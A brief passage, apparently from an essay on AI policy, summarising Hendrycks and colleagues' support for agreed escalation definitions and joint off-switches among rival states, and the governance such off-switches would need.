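Hendrycks and colleagues still support some cooperation. They want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, and they list joint off-switches among the measures that could make deterrence more stable. States that built a joint off-switch would also need a playbook, because they would have to decide who could use it, on what evidence, and when to turn the systems back on.
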